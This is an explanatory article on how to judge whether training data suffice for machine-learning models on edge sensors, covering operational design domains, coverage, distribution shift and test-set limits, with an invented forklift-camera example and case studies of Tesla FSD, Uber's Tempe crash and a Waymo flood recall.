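# Judging whether training data are sufficient for AI on edge sensors

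## Training data, sensors and conditions of use

Edge AI runs a trained machine-learning model on the device that carries the sensor, instead of sending the readings to a distant server. Cameras on vehicles, wristbands that track movement and vibration sensors on pumps can all work this way. These edge devices have limited memory, power and computing capacity. The model learns its behaviour from training data, a collection of sensor readings that usually come with the correct answers, called labels. Unlike an ordinary program, a trained model has no line of code for handling fog that an engineer can find and read, so its behaviour in fog depends on what the training data contained and how well the model generalises from them. Whoever builds or approves the device has to judge whether those data were enough.

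### From the scene to the action

A sensor turns light, pressure or acceleration into a voltage, which an analogue-to-digital converter turns into numbers. *Synthesizing Compact Hardware for Accelerating Inference from Physical Signals in Sensors* (2020) describes these steps for sensor chips in general. Darvishi's *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) explains the remaining steps using an example small enough to count by hand, a motion sensor that distinguishes left-right, up-down and circular gestures from idleness.

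The sensor measures acceleration along three axes every 16 milliseconds. The device collects two seconds of readings, 125 per axis and 375 in all, which take up 750 bytes at two bytes each. Signal processing reduces these to 33 features, 11 per axis: overall strength, three peak amplitudes, three peak frequencies and the power in four frequency bands. A small neural network turns the features into four scores that add up to one, for instance 0.9143 for left-right and 0.0581 for circle, with the remainder split between the other two classes.

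Ordinary program logic determines how the device responds to the scores, and Darvishi treats that logic as part of the model's specification. The program may act on "circle" only when its score is above 0.8, wait until several successive windows give the same result, or enter a fallback state when no class scores high enough. The scores look like probabilities but are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean the model is right nine times in ten.

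A gesture dataset therefore also reflects the sampling rate, mounting angle and enclosure used to record it. Darvishi warns that a model trained on laboratory recordings can fail when the mounting, enclosure, microphone gain or background motion changes. Some wrong actions aren't caused by the data. For example, if a developer sets the threshold too high, the device will suppress correct detections, and more recordings won't fix that.

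### What changes when the model runs on the device

Memory is the obvious constraint. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the smallest devices, gives a range of a few to several hundred kilobytes for working memory, and often less than one megabyte of storage for the program and model together. Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026), in *What changes after deployment?*, include a processor inside the sensor package with 8 kilobytes of memory. They also judge image classification too demanding for useful applications on current hardware of this class, so a safety camera will normally need a larger device. Even on larger devices, developers often shrink the model to fit, typically by converting its internal numbers to integers. Darvishi points out that this conversion changes numerical behaviour, so a test result from the workstation may not hold on the device.

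Humans also do less checking. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, ranks AI systems by how much authority the user keeps, from systems where the user has full authority to systems that nobody can override. A driver has little chance to check a brake that engages within a fraction of a second, even if the driver can formally override it.

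Updates to deployed models come slowly. EASA's guidance covers only models that stay frozen from the moment of approval. The agency has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes in Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* as "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". Aviation is stricter than most settings, and a warehouse operator can move faster, but someone still has to collect data, retrain, test and install. Pavan and colleagues review about 70 research efforts on devices that learn in the field, and they list as a basic constraint that nobody can validate these solutions before they start operating.

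The last difference is that the manufacturer gets very few labels back. *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023) describes person detectors that never transmit raw data, only a summary such as whether someone is present. This is good for privacy but leaves the manufacturer without images or correct answers. Misses are the hardest errors to discover, because a false alarm may prompt a complaint, while a missed person leaves no trace in the output and goes unnoticed unless there is an accident or a witness.

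### The datasets and the conditions they should match

Developers divide their labelled data into separate sets. In EASA's definitions, the training set is used to establish the model's behaviour, the validation set to tune design choices such as the number of layers, and the test set, which is independent of the training set, to assess performance. EASA's glossary defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. Field data are what the sensor records in real use. A high test score therefore indicates good performance on field data that resemble the test data, but does not show whether the field data resemble them.

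Judging whether training data are sufficient requires a written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called the operational design domain (ODD). EASA adapted the term from a standard for automated driving, and its version includes the range of each condition, how often each value occurs and which conditions depend on one another.

Coverage measures a dataset against the operational design domain (ODD). Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, divide it into completeness and representativeness. Completeness is the extent to which a dataset contains every relevant condition and combination of conditions in the ODD. Representativeness is the extent to which the conditions occur in the proportions prescribed for the ODD. Developers need both, because a list of conditions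 does not show how often each one occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that, without the required statistics, systematic distortions are to be expected in training data. How much of either property is enough remains an open question. Stefani and colleagues note that EASA requires evidence for both but sets no numerical threshold.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Imagine a camera on a forklift truck that brakes when a person is in the way. Its makers describe the conditions of use with four factors:

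- light: day, dusk, night or low sun
- air: clear, rain, fog or dust
- posture: upright, crouching or partly hidden
- clothing: dark, light or reflective

That gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. The invented figures for light are as follows.

| Light | Share in the field | Share in the dataset | Dataset share relative to field share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| Dusk | 15% | 10% | two thirds |
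| Night | 25% | 9% | about one third |
| Low sun | 10% | 1% | one tenth |

The invented dataset is complete for light alone, since all four values occur, but it is far from representative. It may not be complete for combinations of factors. One image in a hundred was taken in low sun, so the dataset may contain no image of a crouching person in dark clothing, in rain, against low sun. A coverage gap is a condition or combination that occurs in use but is missing or too rare in the training data.

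Even having data in every cell would not show that the training data are sufficient. In a companion study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) count a combination as covered once it contains a single data point, and they state that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. One image of a crouching figure in fog would meet this criterion, even though a model could learn almost nothing from it.

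### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the training data and the field data. Authors use "drift" and "shift" with overlapping meanings. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) with the three names used below. In what follows, x is the sensor input and y is the correct answer.

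In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a model that learns cats and dogs from photographs but has to classify cartoons. The invented forklift camera faces a milder shift: a person in low sun is still a person, but such images are ten times as common in the field as in the dataset. Suppose the camera misses 1 per cent of people in other light and 20 per cent in low sun. Its miss rate, the share of real hazards it fails to detect, is 1.2 per cent with the dataset's proportions and 2.9 per cent with the field's, even though its performance in each kind of light is unchanged. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this special case as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions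 change.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), while the distribution of sensor readings within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Darvishi observes that idle behaviour can dominate the real use of a motion sensor. Suppose a gesture detector catches 95 per cent of gestures and wrongly fires on 2 per cent of idle windows. In a dataset that is half gestures, 98 per cent of its detections are right. If only one window in a thousand contains a gesture, then 100,000 windows yield 95 correct detections and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 5 per cent are right. In a device that brakes, a detector that did well in the laboratory could therefore cause frequent needless stops, which give drivers a reason to disable it.

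Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer, P(y | x). It can result from sensor drift, a gradual change in what a sensor reports for the same physical input. Pavan and colleagues name ageing, temperature and mechanical stress as causes of drift. A pressure sensor may read 2.00 bar at a true 2.00 bar when it leaves the factory, and at a true 1.95 bar a year later, so a model that learned the old relation now gives the wrong answer for the same reading. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking*, even a uniform displacement of all the readings can cause concept shift, and the inputs alone can have the same distribution before and after a shift. In that case, monitoring the inputs will not reveal the change, and detecting it requires labels, which are scarce. One pressure-sensor system in the survey by Pavan and colleagues corrects itself with occasional reference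 measurements, which serve as labels.

A real cause can fit more than one of these categories. Dust on a lens changes the inputs, and if it hides part of the aisle, it also changes what can be inferred about the aisle from a given image. The categories are still useful because they call for different remedies. More low-sun images may help with low sun, and a new threshold may help with rare gestures, but neither will recalibrate a pressure sensor.

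### Sufficient for which use

A dataset can be sufficient only for a particular use. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, relates sufficiency to the safety requirements that the trained system has to satisfy and the environment in which it operates. The images from the hypothetical forklift might be sufficient for counting pedestrians to plan walkways, where missing one person in twenty hardly matters. Braking would require a far lower miss rate, and the same images could be insufficient.

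Whether training data are sufficient also depends on the device. With a wider lens, a person ten metres away covers fewer pixels, so images from the old lens no longer show what the new camera will record. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives performance requirements from a validated operational design domain (ODD), so the surrounding architecture must pass the model only inputs within that domain.

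In the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021), Lydia Gauerhof, a research engineer at Bosch, describes what happens when a team collects data without first deciding which behaviour counts as a failure. A pedestrian detector keeps mistaking trees for people. The team adds pictures of trees and retrains, then finds another wrong pattern, and so on without end. She argues that the team can stop collecting data only once it has decided what counts as a failure, and that this depends on the rest of the system, since a later tracking stage may catch an implausible detection. In her view, quantity and variety alone do not guarantee that the data are sufficient. That seems right, and it means that a supplier who offers "a million images" has not yet shown that they are enough.

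### Data for training and data for proof

Judging whether there are enough data involves two different amounts, the amount required for the model to work well and the amount the developer needs to show how well it works.

Developers can train on almost any data that improves the model. They may deliberately include more low-sun images than the field would supply, and EASA accepts altered copies of existing images, or synthetic ones, as ways to address missing conditions. Demonstrating a particular miss rate, however, requires independent examples that played no part in building the model, and the number needed depends on that rate. EASA accordingly asks for completeness and representativeness in all three development sets, but specifies the test set for the final check on coverage of the whole ODD.

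Suppose the makers of the invented forklift camera set aside 2,000 randomly chosen images of people from their dataset as a test set. About 20 will show low sun. If the camera misses 5 per cent of people in low sun, the chance that it detects all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent (treating the images as independent). A perfect score on those images is therefore weak evidence that the camera is reliable in low sun. Training on another 5,000 low-sun images might well improve the camera, but the makers would still have only 20 such images to test it on. Conversely, a large, well-proportioned test set can establish very precisely that a model is not good enough.

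Training and testing both need the same scarce recordings. If the makers obtain 500 new low-sun images, they can no longer use any image they train on as independent evidence.

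## How a gap in the training data leads to an unsafe action

A gap in the training data hurts someone only if the missing condition occurs in use, the model responds to it wrongly, and the rest of the system fails to catch the error. Designers can interrupt this sequence at several points, so the same gap may cause a nuisance in one product and a death in another. A crash in fog also does not prove that the training data lacked fog, since the crash may have had another cause.

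### From an unfamiliar image to a missed brake

In the invented example, the forklift camera leaves a dark aisle and faces an open loading door with low sun behind it. A person is crouching in the doorway. Most of the image is white, and the person appears as a dark shape with blurred edges. The training data contain hardly any images like this.

The model produces an output anyway. It applies the same arithmetic to every image, and nothing in that arithmetic checks whether the training data contained anything similar. A toy version of the last step shows how extreme the resulting score can be. Suppose the model reduces each patch of the image to one number, f, which measures the contrast between a figure and its background. In the training data, empty patches have values of f between 0 and 2, and patches with people have values between 4 and 6. Training might then settle on this rule:

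score for "person" = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(f − 3)))

An empty patch with f = 1 gets a "person" score of 0.002, and a person with f = 5 gets 0.998. In low sun, glare washes out the contrast, and the crouching person produces f = 0.5. The score falls to 0.0006, which amounts to 99.94 per cent confidence that the doorway is empty. A reflection on a wet floor could cause the opposite error. It might produce f = 20, far beyond anything in the training data, and its score would differ from 1 only in the twenty-third decimal place. The score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between the two classes, and an input can be far from both that boundary and every training example.

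Real networks combine thousands of features and sometimes give an unfamiliar image a middling score. The program can treat that score as a reason for caution, but designers can't count on getting one. Many object detectors also report only objects whose score exceeds a threshold, so when a detector misses a person, the later stages receive nothing to react to.

Tracking software then links detections from one image to the next. It usually waits for several detections before it treats an object as real, because a truck that braked for every isolated detection would be unusable. Suppose the forklift camera takes ten images a second and the truck brakes after three detections in a row. If the detector finds the person in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the average wait is (1 − p³) / ((1 − p)p³) images.

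| Invented forklift at 3 metres per second | Good light | Facing the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in which the detector finds the person | 95% | 50% |
| Average wait for three detections in a row | 3.3 images | 14 images |
| Distance covered before braking | 1.0 m | 4.2 m |
| Braking distance at 2 m/s² | 2.25 m | 2.25 m |
| Total | 3.25 m | 6.45 m |

If the person is 5 metres ahead, the truck stops in time in good light. When it drives into the sun, the detector still finds the person in half the images, but in the average approach the truck hits them. In practice, successive images are not independent, because glare persists and makes the detector miss the person several times in a row. The truck will therefore stop in time in some approaches, while in others the detector will not find the person at all.

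Tracking software can also lose a person it has already found. It typically keeps an object's record for a few images after the last detection and then deletes it. If the detector then finds the person again, the software may open a new record with no speed or direction, and it needs more images to predict where the person is heading.

A fallback, such as a rule that slows the truck to a crawl whenever the camera's view is poor, could still prevent the accident, but another trained model often triggers it. Suppose the main detector misses 5 per cent of people in low sun. An independent check that catches nine out of ten of those cases would reduce the figure to 0.5 per cent. But a check trained on the same recordings may fail on the same images, which would leave the figure close to 5 per cent.

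The driver is the last defence, but a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 4.5 metres at this speed before the brakes engage. A warning at 5 metres is therefore too late, although it will still appear in the truck's log.

### Why the usual test hides the gap

Developers commonly set aside a random part of their recordings as the test set, so it has roughly the same proportions as the whole dataset, including the same shortage of recordings made in low sun.

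Suppose the forklift camera in the invented example now misses 5 per cent of people in low sun and 0.5 per cent in other light. As before, low sun makes up 1 per cent of the dataset and 10 per cent of field conditions.

| Expected misses per 100,000 people | Low sun | Other light | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the test set's proportions | 50 | 495 | 545 | about 0.55% |
| With the field's proportions | 500 | 450 | 950 | 0.95% |

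The test understates the miss rate in the field by over 40 per cent. It also misleads developers about the main cause of those misses. Low sun accounts for 9 per cent of misses in the test but 53 per cent in the field, so a team that works through its test failures one by one will spend most of its time on other causes.

The difference between the two rates is how much more common the condition is in the field than in the dataset, multiplied by how much worse the model performs under it: (0.10 − 0.01) × (5 − 0.5) = 0.405 percentage points. A condition that is rare in the dataset but common in the field can raise this figure a lot, while one that is also rare in the field can raise it only slightly, however badly the model handles it.

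The weakness is very hard to detect with a realistic test set. Among 2,000 people, the makers should expect the camera to miss about 11. A camera with no weakness in low sun, which missed 0.5 per cent of people in all conditions, would miss about 10, and chance alone changes such a count by about three either way.

The same blind spot affects the choice between models. Suppose the makers are comparing model A, which misses 0.55 per cent of people in every kind of light, with model B, the one in the table. On a validation set with the dataset's proportions, B's expected miss rate is 0.545 per cent, so the two models are about equally likely to score better. In the field, B misses 0.95 per cent and A still misses 0.55 per cent. Training has a similar problem, because most training methods reduce an average error, and one image in a hundred contributes little to an average.

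A larger test set from the same source would measure the 0.545 per cent more precisely, but the miss rate in the field would still be 0.95 per cent. The larger set would also contain more low-sun images. If the makers record the light in each image, they can calculate a separate miss rate for low sun and weight it by low sun's share in the field, which gives the correct 0.95 per cent. They cannot do this for a condition that is absent from the dataset. With no low-sun images, the camera would score 0.5 per cent in the test whether it missed 5 per cent or 50 per cent of people in low sun. If it missed 50 per cent, the field rate would be 5.45 per cent.

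### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Since October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, performs when glare, fog or airborne dust degrades its cameras' view. FSD is a driver-assistance system that drives the car while a human driver is supposed to keep watch. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

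The preliminary evaluation, PE24031, started with four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count was nine crashes, with one person dead and one injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The lost objects and late warnings are the later steps of the sequence described above, but these findings don't establish what started it.

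On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers the estimated 3.2 million vehicles equipped with FSD, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla had begun developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to the regulator. Tesla's analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, because an update can affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla identified no possible effect in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

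The nine crashes are probably not the full count. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The crashes also can't be converted into a rate without the mileage driven in fog or glare. In July 2026, NHTSA requested Tesla's monthly mileage for each driving mode, but not the mileage in those conditions.

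That request is part of a 24-item letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In request 15, the agency asks about the datasets used for two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples in each that represent fog, glare and airborne dust, and the dates on which Tesla expanded or changed the data. It also asks for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. The names and surrounding questions suggest that these updates belong to the software that detects poor visibility. If so, request 15 concerns gaps in the data used to develop the warning, and Tesla's answer may reveal little about the data used to train FSD to detect cars and pedestrians.

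NHTSA also asks Tesla for correct detections, false alarms and misses, but the wording does not require a breakdown by condition. Totals could hide a weakness in glare, just as the forklift's overall score hides its weakness in low sun.

Elsewhere in the letter, the agency lists fifteen public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, about fifty years of driving for one person, and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". That much driving must include a lot of glare, but it becomes training data only when somebody selects and labels the relevant moments. Tesla says its data and labels did not even allow it to identify crashes uniformly.

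Tesla's answer to request 15 was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight other requests, but not for this one. Tesla's figures do not appear to be public, and they may never be. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that Tesla's reply to an earlier round of questions has no public version because the company claimed confidentiality for all of it. The case still seems to be open, since Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the analysis in the present tense.

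NHTSA has not found the training data at fault. The data may have included too few examples of glare, but the published facts also fit other causes. The cameras may have been unable to capture the vehicle ahead, or Tesla may have set the detector's threshold too high or chosen a poor form of alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. A combination of these causes would also fit the facts.

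### The lost history in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In its 2019 final report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, set out almost moment by moment what the car's software registered. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

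The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second). Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in about 30 metres, so the sensors detected her early enough for it to stop.

The software labelled Herzberg a vehicle, then "other", switched between those two several times, and then labelled her a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Under Uber's design, each change of label removed the object's tracking history from the prediction of its path, so the software treated the object as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along its lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but for most of the approach neither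 prediction put her in the car's way.

A correct label might not have solved the problem. The software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, and the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. The developers had written in the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks, which was false where Herzberg crossed. This assumption is also a gap in the conditions of use, but it is in the program's rules, so an audit of the training images would not find it.

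The system identified a collision hazard 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, concerned about false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive while Uber's system drove, and the operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

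More training images of people pushing bicycles at night might have made the classification more stable, but the NTSB's conclusions concern design, supervision and safety management and do not establish a shortage of such images. Keeping the tracking history when the label changed would probably have helped, even if the labels had remained unstable. Driving software has changed a great deal since 2018, but NHTSA also describes software losing track of objects in the Tesla crashes.

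### A car that slowed for the water and drove on

A failure involving a Waymo driverless taxi seems to have started later in the sequence. On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, the empty car entered a flooded road, and Salado Creek swept it away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI (2026).

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), may slow down after detecting standing water on higher-speed roads but fail to stop. Since the software detects the water, more pictures of flooded roads may not fix the problem. The description suggests that the fault lies in the rule or learned behaviour that determines how the car responds to water.

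The public account does not rule out a data gap. Waymo refers to "untraversable" flooded lanes, and a car that detects water may still misjudge its depth. That would be a failure of perception, possibly caused by a gap in the training data, since a shallow puddle and a deep flood can look much the same from above. The car's response to water may also be learned, from a separate dataset with its own gaps.

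The regulator estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect, as one would expect with software, because every car running the same version behaves in the same way. A gap in training data likewise affects the whole fleet. A repair can also spread quickly. Waymo owns its cars, and on the day of the accident it tightened their weather-related restrictions and changed their maps. This interim fix may have come only after a second incident. Fox Business reports that regulators date the first incident to 20 April, but WPXI, citing the *San Antonio Express-News*, describes another empty Waymo car that had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April.

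### Telling a data gap from other causes

Collecting more data is expensive, and it helps only if a shortage of data is part of the problem. To find out whether it is, an investigator needs the raw sensor readings from the event and a log of what each stage did with them: the detector's scores, the tracked objects, the planned action and any warnings. NHTSA requested much of this for the Tesla crashes, including video with and without the system's annotations, vehicle data logs and renderings of the planned path. An investigator can't do most of the following checks if the device stores only its final output, such as "no person".

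| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor limit | Search for the hazard in the raw sensor readings | Neither a person nor a measurement can find it |
| Data gap | Retrain with more examples of the condition and test on independent ones | Misses fall by more than they do after adding as many ordinary examples |
| Decision rule | Replay the event with correct detections inserted by hand | The device still acts wrongly |
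| Software fault | Run the recorded input through the original model and through the device | The outputs differ, or the program departs from its specification |

Investigators should check the sensor's own readings for a sensor limit, because compressed video may have lost detail that the sensor captured. Processing inside the device can also lose detail. Tesla has said publicly that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If that is right, some apparent sensor limits were losses between the sensor and the model. NHTSA has requested the technical description and tests of this method, along with a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. Many sensor limits concern distance. A camera may detect a person at 30 metres in clear air but only at 8 metres in fog, and the remedy could be a lower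 speed or a second kind of sensor. The agency therefore asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

It makes sense to start looking for a data gap by counting examples, which takes little effort. A low count only suggests a gap, since a model may handle a rare condition well if it resembles common ones. Retraining with more examples gives better evidence, provided that the investigator compares the old and new models at the same rate of false alarms. A retrained model that reports "person" more often will miss fewer people even if it has learned nothing about low sun. If more examples bring no improvement, the cause may be a sensor limit, or a model that fits in the device's memory may be too small to learn the distinction.

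The detector may have found the person with a score of 0.6 when the program's decision rule required 0.7. Lowering that threshold would catch the person but also cause more needless braking, and developers are under pressure to raise it. In request 16, NHTSA asks Tesla about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and about any resulting increase in misses.

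A software fault occurs when a program fails to do what its designers specified, as when a camera skips images because its processor has overheated. Uber's one-second delay worked as designed, so it was a bad rule rather than a software fault. Shrinking a model to fit the device can also change its output, as Darvishi warns, so the investigator has to run the version that was installed at the time.

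Several causes can be present at once. Suppose the makers of the invented forklift camera replay 40 cases from a supervised trial in which the system missed a person in low sun. In 10 cases the image is blank white where the person stood. In 6 the detector's score was just below the threshold, in 4 the tracking software dropped a correct detection, and in 2 the device had skipped images. In the other 18 the person is plainly visible in the images, but the detector did not respond. Those 18 are the most likely to come from a data gap, and better training might also raise the scores in the 6 borderline cases. The 16 cases caused by blank areas, tracking errors or skipped images need other repairs.

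The makers then retrain the model twice, once with 500 extra images in ordinary light and once with 500 extra low-sun images. They test the original and both retrained versions on 1,000 independent low-sun encounters, holding the false-alarm rate constant. The original model misses 50 people, the version with extra ordinary-light images misses 48, and the version with extra low-sun images misses 25. The low-sun images clearly helped, so a data gap was part of the problem. But if a quarter of the original 50 misses came from blank white images, as in the trial, the camera never captured about 12 of the 25 people still missed, and more low-sun recordings will not make them visible.

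## Listing the conditions the device will meet

The makers of the hypothetical forklift camera described its conditions of use with four factors: light, air, posture and clothing. They can look for gaps only in the conditions they have listed. If nobody thought of a condition, nobody will label images for it, and counting the labeled images later will not show that it is missing.

### From the intended use to a written domain

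An intended use often starts as one sentence, such as "the truck brakes when a person is in its way". ISO 34503, a standard for describing the operational design domain (ODD) of automated vehicles, divides the surroundings into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as people and vehicles. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that the standard also separates the ODD, the conditions in which a vehicle can operate, from the target operational domain, the conditions in which it will have to operate. The forklift's makers should write down both. If the yard has fog on 20 days a year and the camera can't see people in fog, then fog belongs in the target domain but not in the ODD, and somebody has to decide what the truck does on those days. If the makers write down only the ODD, nobody may notice that the customer's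 yard has fog.

Makers must also decide how to treat conditions that nobody mentions. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes a permissive definition, which includes everything except what it excludes by name, from a restrictive one, which includes only what it names. A restrictive definition is the better default for a safety device, because snow then stays outside the ODD until someone has evidence about it. It still needs precise limits, because naming a condition may include more than the makers have tested. In the restrictive scheme of *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), mentioning an attribute includes all its sub-attributes. "Rain" therefore covers both drizzle and a cloudburst, so makers who have recorded only drizzle must set an upper limit on its intensity.

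Two people should be able to apply each value in the same way. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system similar to the forklift camera, in which three ceiling cameras monitor a production hall and a robot arm stops when they detect a person. The ODD entry for human movement gives a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and records the assumption that the limits apply to everyone the safety function protects. A worker running for a closing door would break that assumption, and an assessor can ask about running because the assumption is written down.

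### Removing only what is impossible

Suppose the forklift's makers add a factor for place, with two values: inside with no open door in view, and at a doorway or in the yard. This doubles the 144 combinations to 288, but some of the new ones cannot occur. Rain, fog and low sun do not reach the aisles, which get daylight only through the roof. That leaves three kinds of light, two kinds of air, three postures and three kinds of clothing, or 54 combinations inside. Adding the 144 for doorways and the yard brings the list to 198.

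A combination of conditions should be removed from the list only if it is physically impossible. A person in the yard without a reflective vest should stay on the list even if the site requires vests, because a visiting lorry driver may not know the rule and the brake has to protect that driver too. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) records dependencies between the things that can degrade a car camera's images, and uses them to discard infeasible combinations. For the six factors grouped under "usage", this reduces 144 combinations to 108. One dependency is that lens scratches and obstructions often occur together, but the grid rightly keeps the scratched, unobstructed lens because that combination is still possible.

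### Using hazards to rank the conditions

Hazard analysis ranks the conditions by risk, whereas a plain list gives the same weight to a person in a reflective vest at noon and a person crouching in a doorway against the sun. In the car industry, engineers take a malfunction, vary the situation around it and rate each case for exposure (how often the situation arises), severity (how badly people could be hurt) and controllability (how easily those involved could avoid the harm). *SAFARI* (2026) draws on such analyses from industrial projects and covers one malfunction, unintended drive force, across different manoeuvres, road layouts, weather, visibility, speeds and traffic participants. For the forklift, low sun at a doorway scores badly on all three ratings because it may happen on every clear winter afternoon, the truck can kill, and the driver has little time to react.

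The camera can also miss a person when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such cases. Engineers who use it search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in a system working as designed. One way to find them is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "as well as" to each element of the system. For example, "more light" suggests glare, and "as well as a person" suggests a mirror, a poster or a shadow. Researchers have adapted the method to computer vision, and the resulting catalogue had 1,469 entries when *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) described it. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) treats the catalogue as a basis for judging how thorough a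 set of test data is.

### From one hazard to a data requirement

Work by Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer shows how hard it is to turn a hazard into a numerical requirement. From a risk assessment, they derived the requirement that a forceful collision between the robot arm and a person be improbable. For the model, this meant a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people within the ODD, which they set at fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. On a deliberately difficult test set, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about 25 per cent. They calculated that combining nine successive images would meet the target, since 0.2518⁹ is about 4 in a million.

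They acknowledge that this works only if the errors are independent, and a worker who bends down to tie a shoe stays down for far more than nine images. The units also don't match, because the calculation gives a probability per group of nine images and the target is a rate per hour. At ten images a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. With a person constantly in view, the expected number of missed groups would be about 0.016 per hour, roughly 1,600 times the target if every miss were dangerous.

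For the invented forklift, the steps might look like this.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The truck hits a person crouching in a doorway with low sun behind them |
| Requirement for the truck | It stops before reaching the person, from 3 metres per second |
| Requirement for the detector | In at least 99% of approaches, it confirms the person while the truck is still 3 metres away (braking takes 2.25 metres) |
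| Condition for the data | Crouching person, open door, sun in view and less than 15° above the horizon |
| Amount for testing | 300 independent approaches, with no failures |
| Label quality | The box contains the whole visible person and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would |

The figure of 300 comes from the 99 per cent. A detector that fails in 1 per cent of approaches would get through 300 approaches without failing only about 5 per cent of the time. Training data need a separate figure, which the makers can't calculate this way because it depends on how quickly the model learns.

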